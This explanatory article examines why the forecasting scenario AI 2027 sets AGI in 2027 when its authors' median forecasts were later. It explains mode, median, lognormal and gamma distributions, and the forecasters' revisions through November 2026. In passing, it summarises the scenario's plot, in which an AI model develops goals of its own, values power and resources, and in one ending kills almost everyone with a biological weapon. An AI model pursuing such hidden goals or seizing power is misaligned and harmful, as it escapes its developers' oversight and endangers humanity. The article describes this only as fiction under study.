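# Dating an AI scenario earlier than its authors' median forecast

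## How a scenario came to be dated 2027 when its authors expected later

An AI scenario is a story, told in order and with dates, of one way artificial intelligence might develop. People write scenarios partly to find out whether their general expectations hold together once they have to name the year, the company and the government's response. A forecaster who is unsure by decades about when machines will match human experts can spread probability over many years, but a scenario's author has to choose when each event happens.

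In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published online on 3 April 2025, AI overtakes the best human programmers in March 2027 and the best humans at everything else by December. But all five authors thought it more likely than not that this would happen after 2027.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the work, is a former OpenAI researcher who runs a small nonprofit that forecasts AI development. According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, he wrote the content with Eli Lifland, who ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of RAND's forecasting initiative; Thomas Larsen, who had founded an AI policy group in Washington; and Romeo Dean, a Harvard student who specialises in AI chips. The blogger Scott Alexander volunteered to rewrite their text in a livelier style. The team drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act out governments and companies, and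 on comments from more than a hundred people. They said they aimed for predictive accuracy, but acknowledged that they were depicting one of many possible futures.

### What happens in which month

The story follows OpenBrain, an invented American company that stands in for whichever real one is ahead. Through 2025 and 2026 its AI agents get better at writing code, and by early 2026 they speed up its algorithmic research by half. In January 2027 a new model, Agent-2, triples the pace. China steals it in February. In March OpenBrain builds Agent-3, a superhuman coder, and runs 200,000 copies of it. By June most of the company's human staff can no longer contribute anything useful, and in July OpenBrain announces that it has reached AGI, artificial general intelligence. (In the authors' later forecasts AGI has a stricter meaning: AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive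 tasks.)

The next model, Agent-4, is better at AI research than any human and has goals of its own. Leaks to the press reveal signs of this, and a committee of officials and executives has to decide whether to slow down. The authors wrote an ending for each choice. If the company races on, the milestones are dated as follows.

| Milestone | Meaning | Month in the story |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | AI that does the best human coder's job in AI research, faster and cheaply enough to run many copies | March 2027 |
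| Superhuman AI Researcher | The same for all the cognitive work of AI research | August 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI vastly better than the best human at AI research | November 2027 |
| Superintelligence | AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task | December 2027 |

In that ending the AIs build robots and factories, and in 2030 they kill almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the slowdown ending the company switches to a safer design and humans survive, with a good deal of luck.

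The authors were more confident in some parts of the scenario than in others. Up to the end of 2026, they mostly extended straight-line trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. From 2027 on, AI speeds up its own development, which they warned is much harder to predict. Even so, they called the pace of change within 2027 roughly their median guess, with anything up to five times faster or slower still plausible. They did expect the starting point, the month in which coding becomes fully automatic, to come later than it does in the scenario.

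### Most likely year, median and percentile

Suppose a builder estimates that a new kitchen has a 10% chance of being finished in week five, 25% in week six, 20% in week seven, 15% in week eight, 10% in week nine, 8% in week ten, and 12% after that. These chances form a probability distribution. Its mode, the single most likely week, is week six, although there is a 75% chance that the job will end in some other week.

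The median is the point by which the chance of being done reaches 50%. That chance is 10% by the end of week five, 35% by the end of week six and 55% by the end of week seven, so the median falls in week seven. Other percentiles work the same way. The 80th percentile is the end of week nine, because there is an 80% chance that the kitchen is ready by then. Forecasters often give an "80% range", which runs from the 10th percentile to the 90th. Here, that is from the end of week five to some time after week ten.

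The median is later than the mode because a project can finish much later than expected, but only a little earlier. The builder can't finish before the cabinets arrive but could finish long after. A distribution with a long tail of late dates is called right-skewed, and forecasts of advanced AI usually have this shape.

### What the authors believed in April 2025

When *AI 2027* was published, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028, and he gave it about a 40% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. Lifland's medians were 2030 for a superhuman coder and 2031 for AGI. In January 2026, after several newspapers had confused the group's old and new forecasts, the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* set out both men's views year by year.

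The most detailed figures are in *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), a technical supplement published with the scenario. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated when the leading company would have a superhuman coder. Nikola Jurkovic was not an author of the scenario itself. Forecasters from the firm FutureSearch contributed their own estimates.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Median | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
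| Kokotajlo | AGI | 2028 | about 40% by the end of 2027 |
| Jurkovic | Superhuman coder | 2028 | 80% range 2026 to 2040 |
| Lifland | Superhuman coder | 2030 | 80% range 2026 to after 2050 |
| Lifland | AGI | 2031 | |
| FutureSearch | Superhuman coder | 2033 | 80% range 2027 to after 2050 |

Larsen, Dean and Alexander's forecasts appear only as part of ranges. In a note to the March 2027 chapter, the authors put their medians for a superhuman coder between 2028 and 2030, and their most likely years at 2027 or 2028. Alexander introduced the scenario on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, in a post called *Introducing AI 2027*, subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". He wrote that the other members of the team, himself included, had medians for the intelligence explosion (the stage at which AI rapidly improves itself) in the later 2020s or early 2030s. He suggested thinking of the story as an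 "80th percentile fast" one, meaning that events had about an 80% chance of going more slowly, which puts its dates at the 20th percentile. For Kokotajlo, they were nearer the 40th.

These final beliefs were later than the dates the team's models produced. Lifland and Jurkovic built two models. The simpler one extends a trend, measured by the AI testing organisation METR, in the length of tasks AI can complete. Length here means the time a skilled human would need. In March 2025 the best public model could do 15-minute tasks with 80% reliability, and the two forecasters assumed that length was doubling about every four and a half months. Lifland's central guess was that a superhuman coder would have to complete tasks that would take a skilled human ten years.

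Getting from 15 minutes to ten years of working time takes about 16 doublings. At a steady pace, they take six years and end in 2031. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, they take about three years and end in 2028, not counting the model's other adjustments, the largest of which is for AI speeding up AI research. Lifland gave each pattern a 45% chance and left 10% for a trend that slows down. He was even less sure of the endpoint, giving it an 80% range from one month to 1,200 years of working time. A small change in assumptions that nobody could check at the time therefore moved the forecast by years.

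Their other model starts from the date AI reaches the top of RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks. It then adds time for each thing the test leaves out, such as handling very large codebases or working without outside feedback. With Lifland's inputs, the trend model gave a median of 2027 and the RE-Bench model gave 2028. With Jurkovic's inputs, both gave 2027.

Lifland's own median was 2030 because he thought the models' reasoning might be muddled, their framework poor or some factor missing, and because other ways of estimating the date gave later dates. He then added a year to get from a superhuman coder to AGI. His caution looks justified, since he revised the two models in May 2025 after outside criticism, and their medians moved to 2029 and 2030.

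FutureSearch was the most sceptical contributor to the supplement. In *Superhuman coding in AI 2027*, Schwarz praised the other forecasts as excellently done but put FutureSearch's median at 2033. He also agreed with the supplement that every model-based forecast had 2027 as one of the most likely years for a superhuman coder, even though FutureSearch's own version of the RE-Bench model had a median of 2032. A year can be among the most likely even when the median is much later, if the remaining probability is spread thinly over many later years.

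Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median forecasts both moved later during the rest of 2025. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the group judged that events were moving about 70–90% as fast as in the scenario.

### How 2027 went in and stayed

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo published an earlier dated scenario, "What 2026 Looks Like", which described AI year by year from 2022 to 2026. He had meant to continue it to AGI and beyond, but later admitted that he "chickened out". His median forecast for AGI was then about 2029, so the story ended about three years before that, and he never had to choose a year for AGI.

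The piece made Kokotajlo's name as a forecaster. It anticipated models that reason step by step in text, the use of more computing power when answering, American controls on chip exports, and training runs costing $100 million. Alexander's list of its mistakes is short. Kokotajlo had put the export controls in mid-2024, but they came in late 2022. He had expected AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but it did so in 2022. He had also predicted a rise in AI-made propaganda, which had not materialised. Alexander was by then a colleague of Kokotajlo's, so his praise should be treated with some caution. Still, both of the dated misses happened sooner than Kokotajlo had predicted, so he had little reason to worry that his dates were too early.

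OpenAI hired him in 2022, and while he worked there he was limited in what he could publish about the future. His median forecast had been around 2070 in 2018 and 2030 by late 2020. It fell to 2027 around the end of 2022 and stayed there for two years.

The sequel began in that period, though accounts differ on when. In an August 2026 interview for episode *50* of AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Lifland said he wrote most of the first version in early 2024, with a bit of help from Kokotajlo. The AI Futures Project also says the first draft was started in January 2024. Alexander wrote in April 2025 that the project began "last summer". They may be counting from different points, because Kokotajlo left OpenAI and founded the organisation in 2024, and Larsen joined around the middle of that year. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 on either date, so the team set AGI in that year.

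Kokotajlo's reasons at the time were mostly intuitive. As Lifland told AXRP, Kokotajlo thought AI was already very good at most things except long tasks with many steps, where it has to notice its own mistakes and change its approach. Companies had hardly begun to train for that, so a few more tenfold increases in such training might be enough. He also could not find a benchmark on which AI would still fall short of the top score after 2027 if the trend continued. A rough early version of the RE-Bench model also supported his view.

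Lifland later argued that an early start and a fast finish go together. If coding is fully automated early, that suggests it took less computing power and less new research than people feared, so the remaining steps to superintelligence are likely to be short as well. This argument makes the story more coherent, but it doesn't affect how likely the early start is.

Lifland thought the scenario he was drafting was set much too early. In January 2024 his median for AGI was 2038. It fell to 2035 by the middle of the year and 2032 by December, as he saw higher benchmark scores than he had expected and early results from the timelines model. In February 2025, about two months before publication, lead author Kokotajlo announced that his median had moved from 2027, the scenario's date, to 2028. His main reason was the argument that Lifland and Jurkovic had been developing for the supplement, which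 was meant to support the scenario. He added that a slowdown in gains from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, had probably also shaped his intuitions.

By then the scenario's dates were hard to change. Kokotajlo has said that the authors finished the draft in December 2024 and spent the following months editing it in response to comments. They had written the story one period at a time, each following from the last, and had already thrown out a complete version and started again. Some numbers, such as those for computing power, were easy to update, but moving the whole course of events to 2028 or 2029 was, by Lifland's account, "a pretty large amount of work". Alexander wrote that it "would be annoying to change".

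The team considered a rewrite that pushed everything back by about a year. Kokotajlo said they decided against it because it would have taken a lot of extra time and would not really have changed any of the implications. He also said they would have rewritten the story if the timelines model had made 2027 look implausible. Being plausible is a much easier test to pass than being the authors' central expectation. A year with a 40% chance easily passes it, and many people would say that a year with a 15% chance does too.

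The team meant the scenario to represent Kokotajlo's view, so they didn't average their members' views, which would have given a later year. Lifland also thought it better to give one person the final say than to design a forecast by committee, and he and the others found 2027 plausible enough to work with. He has since said that it probably would have been reasonable for him to push for a date between his own view and Kokotajlo's, but that he didn't really consider it at the time.

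The first draft used 2027, which was Kokotajlo's median at the time. By April 2025, when the scenario came out, 2027 was only his most likely year. This was disclosed in a footnote at publication and, since November 2025, in a note on the front page.

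## The most likely year and the median year

In April 2025, Kokotajlo's most likely year for AGI was only one year before his median. This gap depends largely on how unsure the forecaster is, and it can be several years for someone who is very unsure.

### Why the late tail is longer

AGI could arrive much later than expected but only a little earlier. One reason is that mistakes in estimating a duration tend to multiply or divide it by some factor. The time a project needs is roughly the amount of work divided by the speed of working. If a forecaster expected AGI in three years but had either of these wrong by a factor of two, it would arrive in 18 months or six years, which is a year and a half early or three years late.

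With AI there is another reason to expect a long tail. Lifland told AXRP that companies can't keep increasing their computing power and research staff as fast as they have been. He thought Anthropic had been at least tripling its research workforce and couldn't keep that up into the 2030s. If AI hasn't taken over much of the research within a few years, both inputs will grow more slowly, and the remaining work will take longer. A discussion on the AI Futures Project's blog gives the same reason for the skew in the project's model forecasts.

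The forecasters' own figures have this shape. In August 2026 Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleague Brendan Halstead, who was giving his own forecast for the first time, estimated when an Automated Coder would arrive. This is an AI good enough that the leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* has these dates:

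| Forecaster | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo's 10th percentile is ten months before his median, and his 90th is almost two and a half years after it. Lifland's 10th percentile is about two and a half years before his median, and his 90th is more than forty years after it.

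### The formulas, with an example

The lognormal distribution is a simple curve that leans this way. The logarithm of the wait follows the ordinary bell curve, so a wait of less than half the median is exactly as likely as a wait of more than twice the median. The distribution's two parameters are the median wait, m, and σ (sigma), which measures how unsure the forecaster is. About two-thirds of the probability lies between m divided by exp(σ) and m multiplied by exp(σ), where exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x.

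An illustrative forecast has a median wait of three years from the start of April 2025, with σ = 0.5. It is close to what Kokotajlo said at the time, but it is not any author's actual distribution.

| Statistic | Formula | In the illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Mode (the peak of the curve) | m·exp(−σ²) | 2.34 years, or August 2027 |
| Median | m | 3 years, or April 2028 |
| Mean (the average wait) | m·exp(σ²/2) | 3.40 years, or August 2028 |

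The mode is the wait at which the curve is highest. The curve's height at a wait of t years is proportional to (1/t)·exp(−(ln t − ln m)²/2σ²). The second factor is largest when t equals the median, m. The first factor, 1/t, makes the peak earlier than the median because a doubling of the wait covers more time the later it starts. Going from one year to two takes 12 months, and going from two to four takes 24, so the same probability is spread over more time and the curve is lower. At the peak, the slope of the logarithm of the height with respect to ln t is zero, which gives −1 − (ln t − ln m)/σ² = 0, so ln t = ln m − σ².

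Divided into calendar years, the illustration looks like this:

| Year | Chance of arriving in that year | Chance of having arrived by its end |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 (from April) | under 1% | under 1% |
| 2026 | 14% | 14% |
| 2027 | 29% | 43% |
| 2028 | 24% | 67% |
| 2029 | 15% | 82% |
| 2030 | 8% | 90% |
| Later | 10% | |

2027 is the most likely year, but a forecast of 2027 still has a 71% chance of being wrong, compared with 76% for 2028. The peak and the median differ more in the direction of their errors. An event that follows this curve has a 69% chance of coming after the August 2027 peak, but is equally likely to come before or after the median. The median also gives the smallest average error, at just under 16 months, compared with 17 for the peak.

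The gap between mode and median depends heavily on σ. Doubling σ to 1 leaves the median in April 2028 but moves the peak up to May 2026 and makes 2026 the most likely year, at 21%. A forecaster who becomes less sure but keeps the same median therefore has to name an earlier most likely year, because the curve flattens out to the right.

The chance that the event has happened by the peak also depends only on σ. It is 31% when σ is 0.5 and 16% when σ is 1. This helps explain how a story set in 2027 could be near the 40th percentile of Kokotajlo's forecast and near the 20th for colleagues who also thought 2027 was one of the most likely years. Their forecasts were later than his, and some were much more spread out.

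Of the August 2026 forecasts, Kokotajlo's fits a lognormal curve well. Counting from mid-August, his 10th percentile is 5 months away, his median 15 and his 90th percentile 44, so each is about three times the one before. Lifland's median is four times as far away as his 10th percentile, but his 90th percentile is about 13 times as far away as his median. Halstead's figures show a similar pattern. For Lifland and Halstead, a lognormal curve would understate the chance of a very long wait.

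Long tails are also a reason to quote medians instead of averages. Moving Lifland's 90th percentile from 2070 to 2170 could add decades to his average wait but wouldn't change his median. If a forecaster thinks there is some chance that the event will never happen, the average is infinite, but the median is still finite as long as that chance is below 50%.

### Where the most likely year is a poor guide

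Suppose an old boiler has a 10% chance of breaking down in any year, provided it hasn't broken down already. The chance that it breaks down in the first year is 10%. For the second year it is 9%, because the boiler has to survive the first, and for the third it is 8.1%. The first year is therefore the most likely. But the chance that it has broken down is 47% by the end of the sixth year and 52% by the end of the seventh, so the median is in the seventh year.

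If the boiler survives its first year, the second becomes the most likely year for it to fail, and then the third. Someone who reported only the most likely year would say "this year" every January until the boiler failed. The median would also become a year later each time, but a listener who heard it would know to expect a wait of several years.

AI forecasters don't usually assume the chance is the same each year, since most expect progress to build up. But the boiler example shows that someone can think this year is the most likely one and still think the event is probably years away.

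The most likely period can also depend on how the forecaster groups the years. In the illustration, 2027 is the most likely single year. But if the years are grouped in threes, 2028–2030 is the most likely period, with 47% against 43% for 2025–2027, and it doesn't include 2027. Grouping the years differently doesn't change the median, which is in April 2028.

Changing the scale can also move the peak. Suppose someone draws the same forecast with equal space for every doubling of the wait, so that the stretch from one year to two is as wide as the stretch from two to four. The factor 1/t then drops out, and the curve peaks at the median, April 2028. Both drawings are correct. The first shows which month is most likely, and the second is better for finding the most likely stretch of time that ends twice as far from the starting date as it begins. That stretch runs from May 2027 to June 2029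 and has about 51% of the probability.

This matters for Lifland and his colleagues because their model measures progress in effective compute rather than calendar time. Effective compute is the computing power used to train the leading AI, multiplied by a factor for better algorithms and data. The most likely amount of effective compute needed for an Automated Coder may not correspond to the most likely date. If effective compute grows along a known path, the median amount does correspond to the median date, because converting compute to dates keeps the outcomes in the same order. In practice the path is uncertain too, so the forecasters have to simulate it.

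### Medians of separate stages don't add up

When a forecast has more than one stage, subtracting one stage's median date from the next stage's doesn't necessarily give the median time between them. In the forecasts Lifland described to AXRP, his median was 2032 for an Automated Coder and 2035 for AGI. Those dates are three years apart, but his median for the step between them was about 1.25 years. He attributed the difference to adding two distributions with long tails.

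An invented example shows how this happens. Two jobs have to be done one after the other. Each has a 60% chance of taking one year and a 40% chance of taking ten, regardless of how long the other takes. The median for each job is one year, but the chance that both take one year is only 36% (60% of 60%). It is more likely that at least one takes ten, so the median for the pair is 11 years, not two. Medians generally can't be added the way averages can, which here are 4.6 years for each job and 9.2 for both.

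Subtracting one of Lifland's medians from the other therefore suggests a slower takeoff than he expected. The scenario's takeoff, from a superhuman coder in March to superintelligence in December, is closer to his views than that subtraction implies, but it is still faster than he expected. His median time from an Automated Coder to superintelligence was about two years, and he thought there was a one-in-five chance that it would take ten years or more.

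A single model can also produce two different dates that are both described as "median". The AI Futures Project distinguishes the median arrival date from the "arrival date with median parameters". To get the first, the forecasters run the model many times with inputs drawn at random and take the date by which half of the runs have reached the milestone. To get the second, they set every input to its median and run the model once. The two dates can be far apart.

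### How the forecasts moved

The table below lists Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts from April 2025 to November 2026. The milestones are on separate lines because they are not equivalent. An Automated Coder is a somewhat weaker milestone than the superhuman coder it replaced, and a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) comes between either of them and AGI.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Most likely year |
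|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2028–2030 (range for the scenario's authors) | 2030 | 2027 or 2028 (all authors) |
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 | 2027 (Kokotajlo) |
| January 2026 | Automated Coder | late 2029 | early 2032 | |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 | around 2028 or 2029 (both) |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | |
| April 2026 | AGI | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 | |
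| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | |
| August 2026 | SAR | end of 2028 | | |
| November 2026 | SAR | 2027 | 2027 | 2027 (both) |
| November 2026 | AGI | 35–65% chance before 2028 (range for all forecasters) | same range | |

Medians moved later for the first nine months. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was the end of 2029 by August 2025 and 2030 by November. Lifland's moved to 2033 in July and 2035 in November. He attributed the July change partly to corrections to the model published with the scenario, and the November change to early results from its replacement.

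The replacement, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model. Much of the difference came from correcting a mistake about how AI speeds up its own development. In the old model, if AI made researchers twice as productive, software improved twice as fast. The new model accounts for researchers making the easy discoveries first, which means the same effort brings less progress later.

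In January 2026, Lifland's final forecast for an Automated Coder was about a year and a half later than the new model's. His AGI forecast was about a year and a half earlier than the model's, because the model left out the automation of chip research and of the wider economy.

The most likely year changed less than the median. In the AXRP interview, published in August 2026 but using figures from January, Lifland said that the most likely year was still around 2028 or 2029 for both men and was "not that different" from before. That is fair for Lifland, whose median for AGI had moved by about four years. It is more debatable for Kokotajlo, whose most likely year had moved from 2027 to 2028 or 2029 while his median had moved by two to three years. Lifland thought that Kokotajlo still gave AGI about a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, half the chance he had given it when the scenario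 was published.

But by then, the most likely year may not have been much more likely than the years around it. As a rough check, a lognormal curve with a median of December 2030 and a 20% chance by the end of 2027 gives about 13% to 2027, 12% to 2028 and 10% to 2029. The curve peaks a little earlier than Lifland reported, so its shape can't be quite right. But when the chances are this close, a change of one or two percentage points is enough to change the most likely year.

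The medians had been moving later, but in April 2026 *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's and Lifland's dates for an Automated Coder and for AGI about a year and a half earlier. New models had continued the fast trend in the length of coding tasks that AI could complete. The two forecasters had estimated that this length doubled every five and a half months, but Kokotajlo now estimated four months and Lifland four and a half. Kokotajlo was also impressed enough by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to lower his requirement for an Automated Coder from tasks that take a person three years to tasks that take one year. At a steady doubling every four months, that change alone moves his date about six months earlier.

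By August they had two more ways to estimate the date, both independent of task length. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which they preferred, extrapolates how much AI speeds up software engineers. Kokotajlo's central guess was that engineers were working twice as fast with AI as without it. He expected the extra speed to double every five months and thought an Automated Coder would correspond to a speed-up of 20 times. The extra speed then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

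But the starting point is hard to measure. A METR study found speed-ups of 1.04 to 1.2 times, which METR considered too low, while Anthropic's staff estimated a fourfold speed-up in an internal survey. Starting from 1.2 would move the date to May 2029, and starting from 4 would move it to September 2027.

In the full model, AI also speeds up research along the way, and Kokotajlo's final median was November 2027. He was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date. Their agreement is some evidence for that date, but he chose the inputs to all three himself, and he and his colleagues acknowledged they might have been unconsciously biased towards what they already believed.

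He also compared reality with the scenario, in which he and his colleagues had an Automated Coder arrive around the start of 2027, 21 months after publication. At 75% of the scenario's pace, 21 months become 28, which gives mid-2027, and at 60% the date would be early 2028. He moved his forecast one month earlier because of this comparison.

The August forecasts also make different assumptions from earlier ones, so the two are not fully comparable. The AI Futures Project decided that all its forecasts would from then on assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government stepping in to slow it down. Its earlier documents had implied that the forecasts allowed for such delays, but some forecasters had been leaving them out.

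### What changed in November 2026

On 5 November 2026 METR published the results of an 11-week investigation at Anthropic, based on internal data and staff interviews. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the main findings. METR used an index that combines scores from many tests, most of which have clear goals and checkable answers. Anthropic's models had been gaining about 15 points a year on this index. From October 2025 they gained about 29 a year, 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other assumptions about the tests' difficulty gave speedups from 1.1 to 2.9 times.

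METR concluded that faster growth in training compute couldn't explain the change, but the public version of its report leaves out the specific evidence for this. METR guessed that by October 2026 about 80% of the extra speed came from AI itself, and stressed that the figure was very uncertain.

Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published a new forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They calculated that if METR was right, AI was speeding up progress to about 1.7 times what it would otherwise have been. (The extra speed is 0.9 times the old pace, and 80% of that is about 0.7.) Even in the most aggressive of their model forecasts from less than three months earlier, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance. On this measure, reality was now five months ahead of the scenario.

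All the authors now expected a SAR to arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. In the scenario it arrives in August of that year. METR's report was the biggest reason for the change, but the authors also tried several simple extrapolations. If AI's skill at choosing and interpreting experiments keeps improving at its recent rate, it reaches the required level in July or September 2027. Extrapolating the speed-ups reported by Anthropic's staff gives mid-2028, and extrapolating the share of research tasks that AI has taken over gives late 2027. When the authors kept only the runs of their full model that matched METR's estimate, the median was February 2027. Adding a second condition, that the speed-up had been only 1.2 times in May, made the date later still.

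For this milestone, the most likely year and the median year had become the same. A year with more than half of the probability must be the most likely year and must also contain the median.

The median year for AGI is less clear-cut because the forecasters gave it between a 35% and a 65% chance of arriving before 2028. The median falls in 2027 for those at the top of that range and later for those at the bottom. Even for a forecaster at 35%, another year would need more than a third of the probability to be more likely than 2027.

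The condition about a slowdown matters, especially because the authors were calling for one. Suppose someone thinks a SAR has a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 if nobody slows down, and sees a 30% chance of a slowdown long enough to rule that year out. The overall chance for 2027 is then 42%, and the median moves to a later year.

Others thought the forecasters had moved too far. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) says he at first largely endorsed METR's findings on how far AI speeds up AI research, but became less comfortable with the conclusions people were drawing from them. Those who expect AGI to take a long time mostly doubt the next step, from a SAR to an AI that matches top experts in every field, because it may need data from outside AI research that is slow to collect. METR's report doesn't address this bottleneck, and Tadepalli was undecided about it,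 though he found it plausible. He also thought that more computing power for experiments, as opposed to training, probably explained some of the speed-up. The data bottleneck would affect only the forecast for AGI, which is a good reason to keep it separate from the forecast for a SAR.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, agreed with the direction of the change but thought it should be smaller. In *Quickly, There’s No Time* (2026), he put the chance of a SAR in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under 50%". He also said he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028 and nobody had slowed down. He gave no exact figures, but judging by these statements, his most likely year for a SAR is probably still 2027 and his median is probably in 2028. In April 2025, Kokotajlo's most likely year for AGI was also 2027 and his median was also 2028.

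## Why a story built from likely steps runs fast and smooth

Mowshowitz's remarks imply a most likely year for a single event, a SAR. A scenario contains dozens of events, each leading to the next, and an obvious way to write one is to keep asking what is most likely to happen next. A scenario written this way usually reaches its last event sooner than the most likely date for that event, and it has fewer surprises than real history.

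### Five stages that each take their most likely time

A hypothetical project has five stages of two jobs each, all done one after another. A job takes six months on average, and an unfinished job is equally likely to end in the coming month however long it has already taken. The length of a stage then follows a gamma distribution with shape 2 (the number of jobs) and scale 6 months.

The height of this curve at t months is proportional to t·exp(−t/6). The curve peaks at t = 6, so a stage's most likely length is six months. It is right-skewed, with a median of about ten months and an average of 12.

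If a story gives every stage its most likely length, the project finishes in 30 months. But the total time for all ten jobs follows a gamma curve with shape 10, whose height is proportional to t⁹·exp(−t/6). That curve peaks at 9 × 6 = 54 months and has its median near 58. The chance of finishing within 30 months is about 3%, because on average only about five of the ten jobs would be done by then.

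No single stage in the story is unusually fast, since each has a 26% chance of taking six months or less. But the story has no slow stages, and five stages usually include some. A commenter made this point under *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong. Fast stages don't save enough time to make up for slow ones.

All this assumes that the stages are independent, so that a slow first stage doesn't make a slow second stage any more or less likely. At the other extreme, they could be perfectly correlated, so that the length of one determines the lengths of all the others.

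| | Independent stages | Perfectly correlated stages |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the story | 30 months | 30 months |
| Most likely total | 54 months | 30 months |
| Median total | 58 months | 50 months |
| Average total | 60 months | 60 months |
| Chance of finishing within 30 months | 3% | 26% |

If the steps are perfectly correlated, 30 months is the most likely total, though still well short of the median. In most real projects, the steps are partly correlated. The stages of AI development share causes, such as the growth of computing power, and Lifland's view that an early start and a fast finish go together implies a fairly strong correlation. For an author who accepts that view, adding up the most likely steps produces a smaller error.

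Giving each stage its median length would only partly help. The story would then take 50 months, and if the stages are independent, the chance of finishing them all by then is about one in three.

### Why the most likely path can be untypical

The 30-month story is still the most likely path in the sense that no exact list of five stage lengths is more likely than six months for each. But if the stages are independent, there is a 93% chance that at least one takes more than a year, and in this story none does.

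Another commenter on *Checking in on AI-2027* used a random picture to illustrate the problem. Each pixel independently has a 51% chance of being black and a 49% chance of being white. The most likely picture is entirely black, but almost every picture generated this way is about half white.

If a picture has 100 pixels, the all-black one is about seven times as likely as any particular picture with 49 white pixels. But there are about 10²⁹ pictures with 49 white pixels, and the chance of getting the all-black one is less than one in 10²⁹.

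The commenter borrowed a solution from physics. Knowing the most likely position of every particle in a box of gas is useless, so physicists look at quantities that describe the whole box. For the picture, one such quantity could be the number of white pixels, whose most likely value is 49. For a scenario, the commenter suggested the number of breakthroughs by a given date.

Lifland gave AXRP an example closer to the scenario, in which something extraordinary has a 3% chance of happening each month. In any one month it most likely doesn't happen, so an author who goes month by month and always picks the likelier outcome will never include it. April 2025 through December 2027, when superintelligence arrives in the scenario, is 33 months. The chance of no such event in that time is 0.97³³, or about 37%, which leaves a 63% chance of at least one. A story without any such event is over 30 times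 as likely as a story with exactly one in a particular month, but it is still probably wrong.

Leaving shocks out of a story makes it smooth, but makes it too fast only if shocks cause delays on average. If half of them saved two months and the other half caused a year's delay, each would add five months on average, and a story without any would end too early. If shocks were as likely to save six months as to add six, leaving them out would make the story less eventful without biasing its date.

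Choosing the most likely next step can also miss the most likely path. For example, a government might have a 60% chance of leaving AI companies alone and a 40% chance of stepping in. If it leaves them alone, four companies are equally likely to take the lead. If it steps in, there is a 90% chance it backs the company already ahead. An author who always chooses the most likely next step has the government stay out and then picks one of the four companies, a path with a 15% chance. The path in which the government steps in and backs the leader has a 36% chance, but the author ruled it out at the first step.

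The same problem occurs in language models, which produce text by assigning a probability to each possible next word. Researchers have often found that the text a model rates most likely is degenerate. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel argue in *MAP's not dead yet* that this can happen even with a perfect model, though some researchers had blamed faults in the models. A tiny amount of repetitive junk in the training data is enough to cause it. If one document in a thousand is the same blank page and all the others differ from one another, the blank page is the most likely document. Yoshida and colleagues propose excluding degenerate texts and searching for the most likely text among the rest. Lifland has described doing something similar by judgement when writing the scenario.

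### The choice of categories

Which option is most likely also depends on how finely someone divides the options. Lifland's example is the goals of the AI in the scenario. If an author lists possible goals in great detail, the most likely one may be that the AI is very well aligned, meaning it has the goals its developers intended, because each specific way of going wrong is less likely. With invented numbers, good alignment might have a 25% chance and each of five misaligned goals a 15% chance. Good alignment would then be the most likely option, even though misalignment had a 75% chance overall.

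Lifland and his co-authors thought misalignment was more likely overall, so they first decided that the AI would be misaligned and then picked one of the likelier specific goals. Their AI comes to value, for their own sake, things that are useful for almost any goal, such as power and resources. Lifland recalled giving that goal perhaps a 10% or 20% chance.

Technical breakthroughs raise the same difficulty. Just before the superhuman coder arrives, the scenario's AIs gain a shared memory bank and "neuralese recurrence", which lets a model pass its internal numbers forward instead of putting its thoughts into words. Lifland said either of these was probably less than 50% likely to come so soon, and far less likely in any given month. An author who included only what was likely in each month might never include a breakthrough. The team instead assumed some breakthroughs would probably happen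 by then, and chose the ones that seemed most likely.

A made-up example supports that decision. Suppose there are ten possible breakthroughs, each with a 2% chance per month, over the 23 months from April 2025 to February 2027. Each has only a 37% chance in that time, so a story that includes only events more likely than not would leave out all ten. Yet there is a 99% chance that at least one happens, and the expected number is almost four. Leaving them all out would make the story too slow, so choosing likely steps doesn't always make a story too fast.

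Stage lengths depend on categories too. The five-stage project can be divided differently without changing anything about the work:

| Equal parts | Most likely length of each part | Length of the story | Chance of finishing by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54 months | 54 months | 41% |
| 2 | 24 months | 48 months | 28% |
| 5 | 6 months | 30 months | 3% |
| 10 | 0 months | 0 months | 0% |

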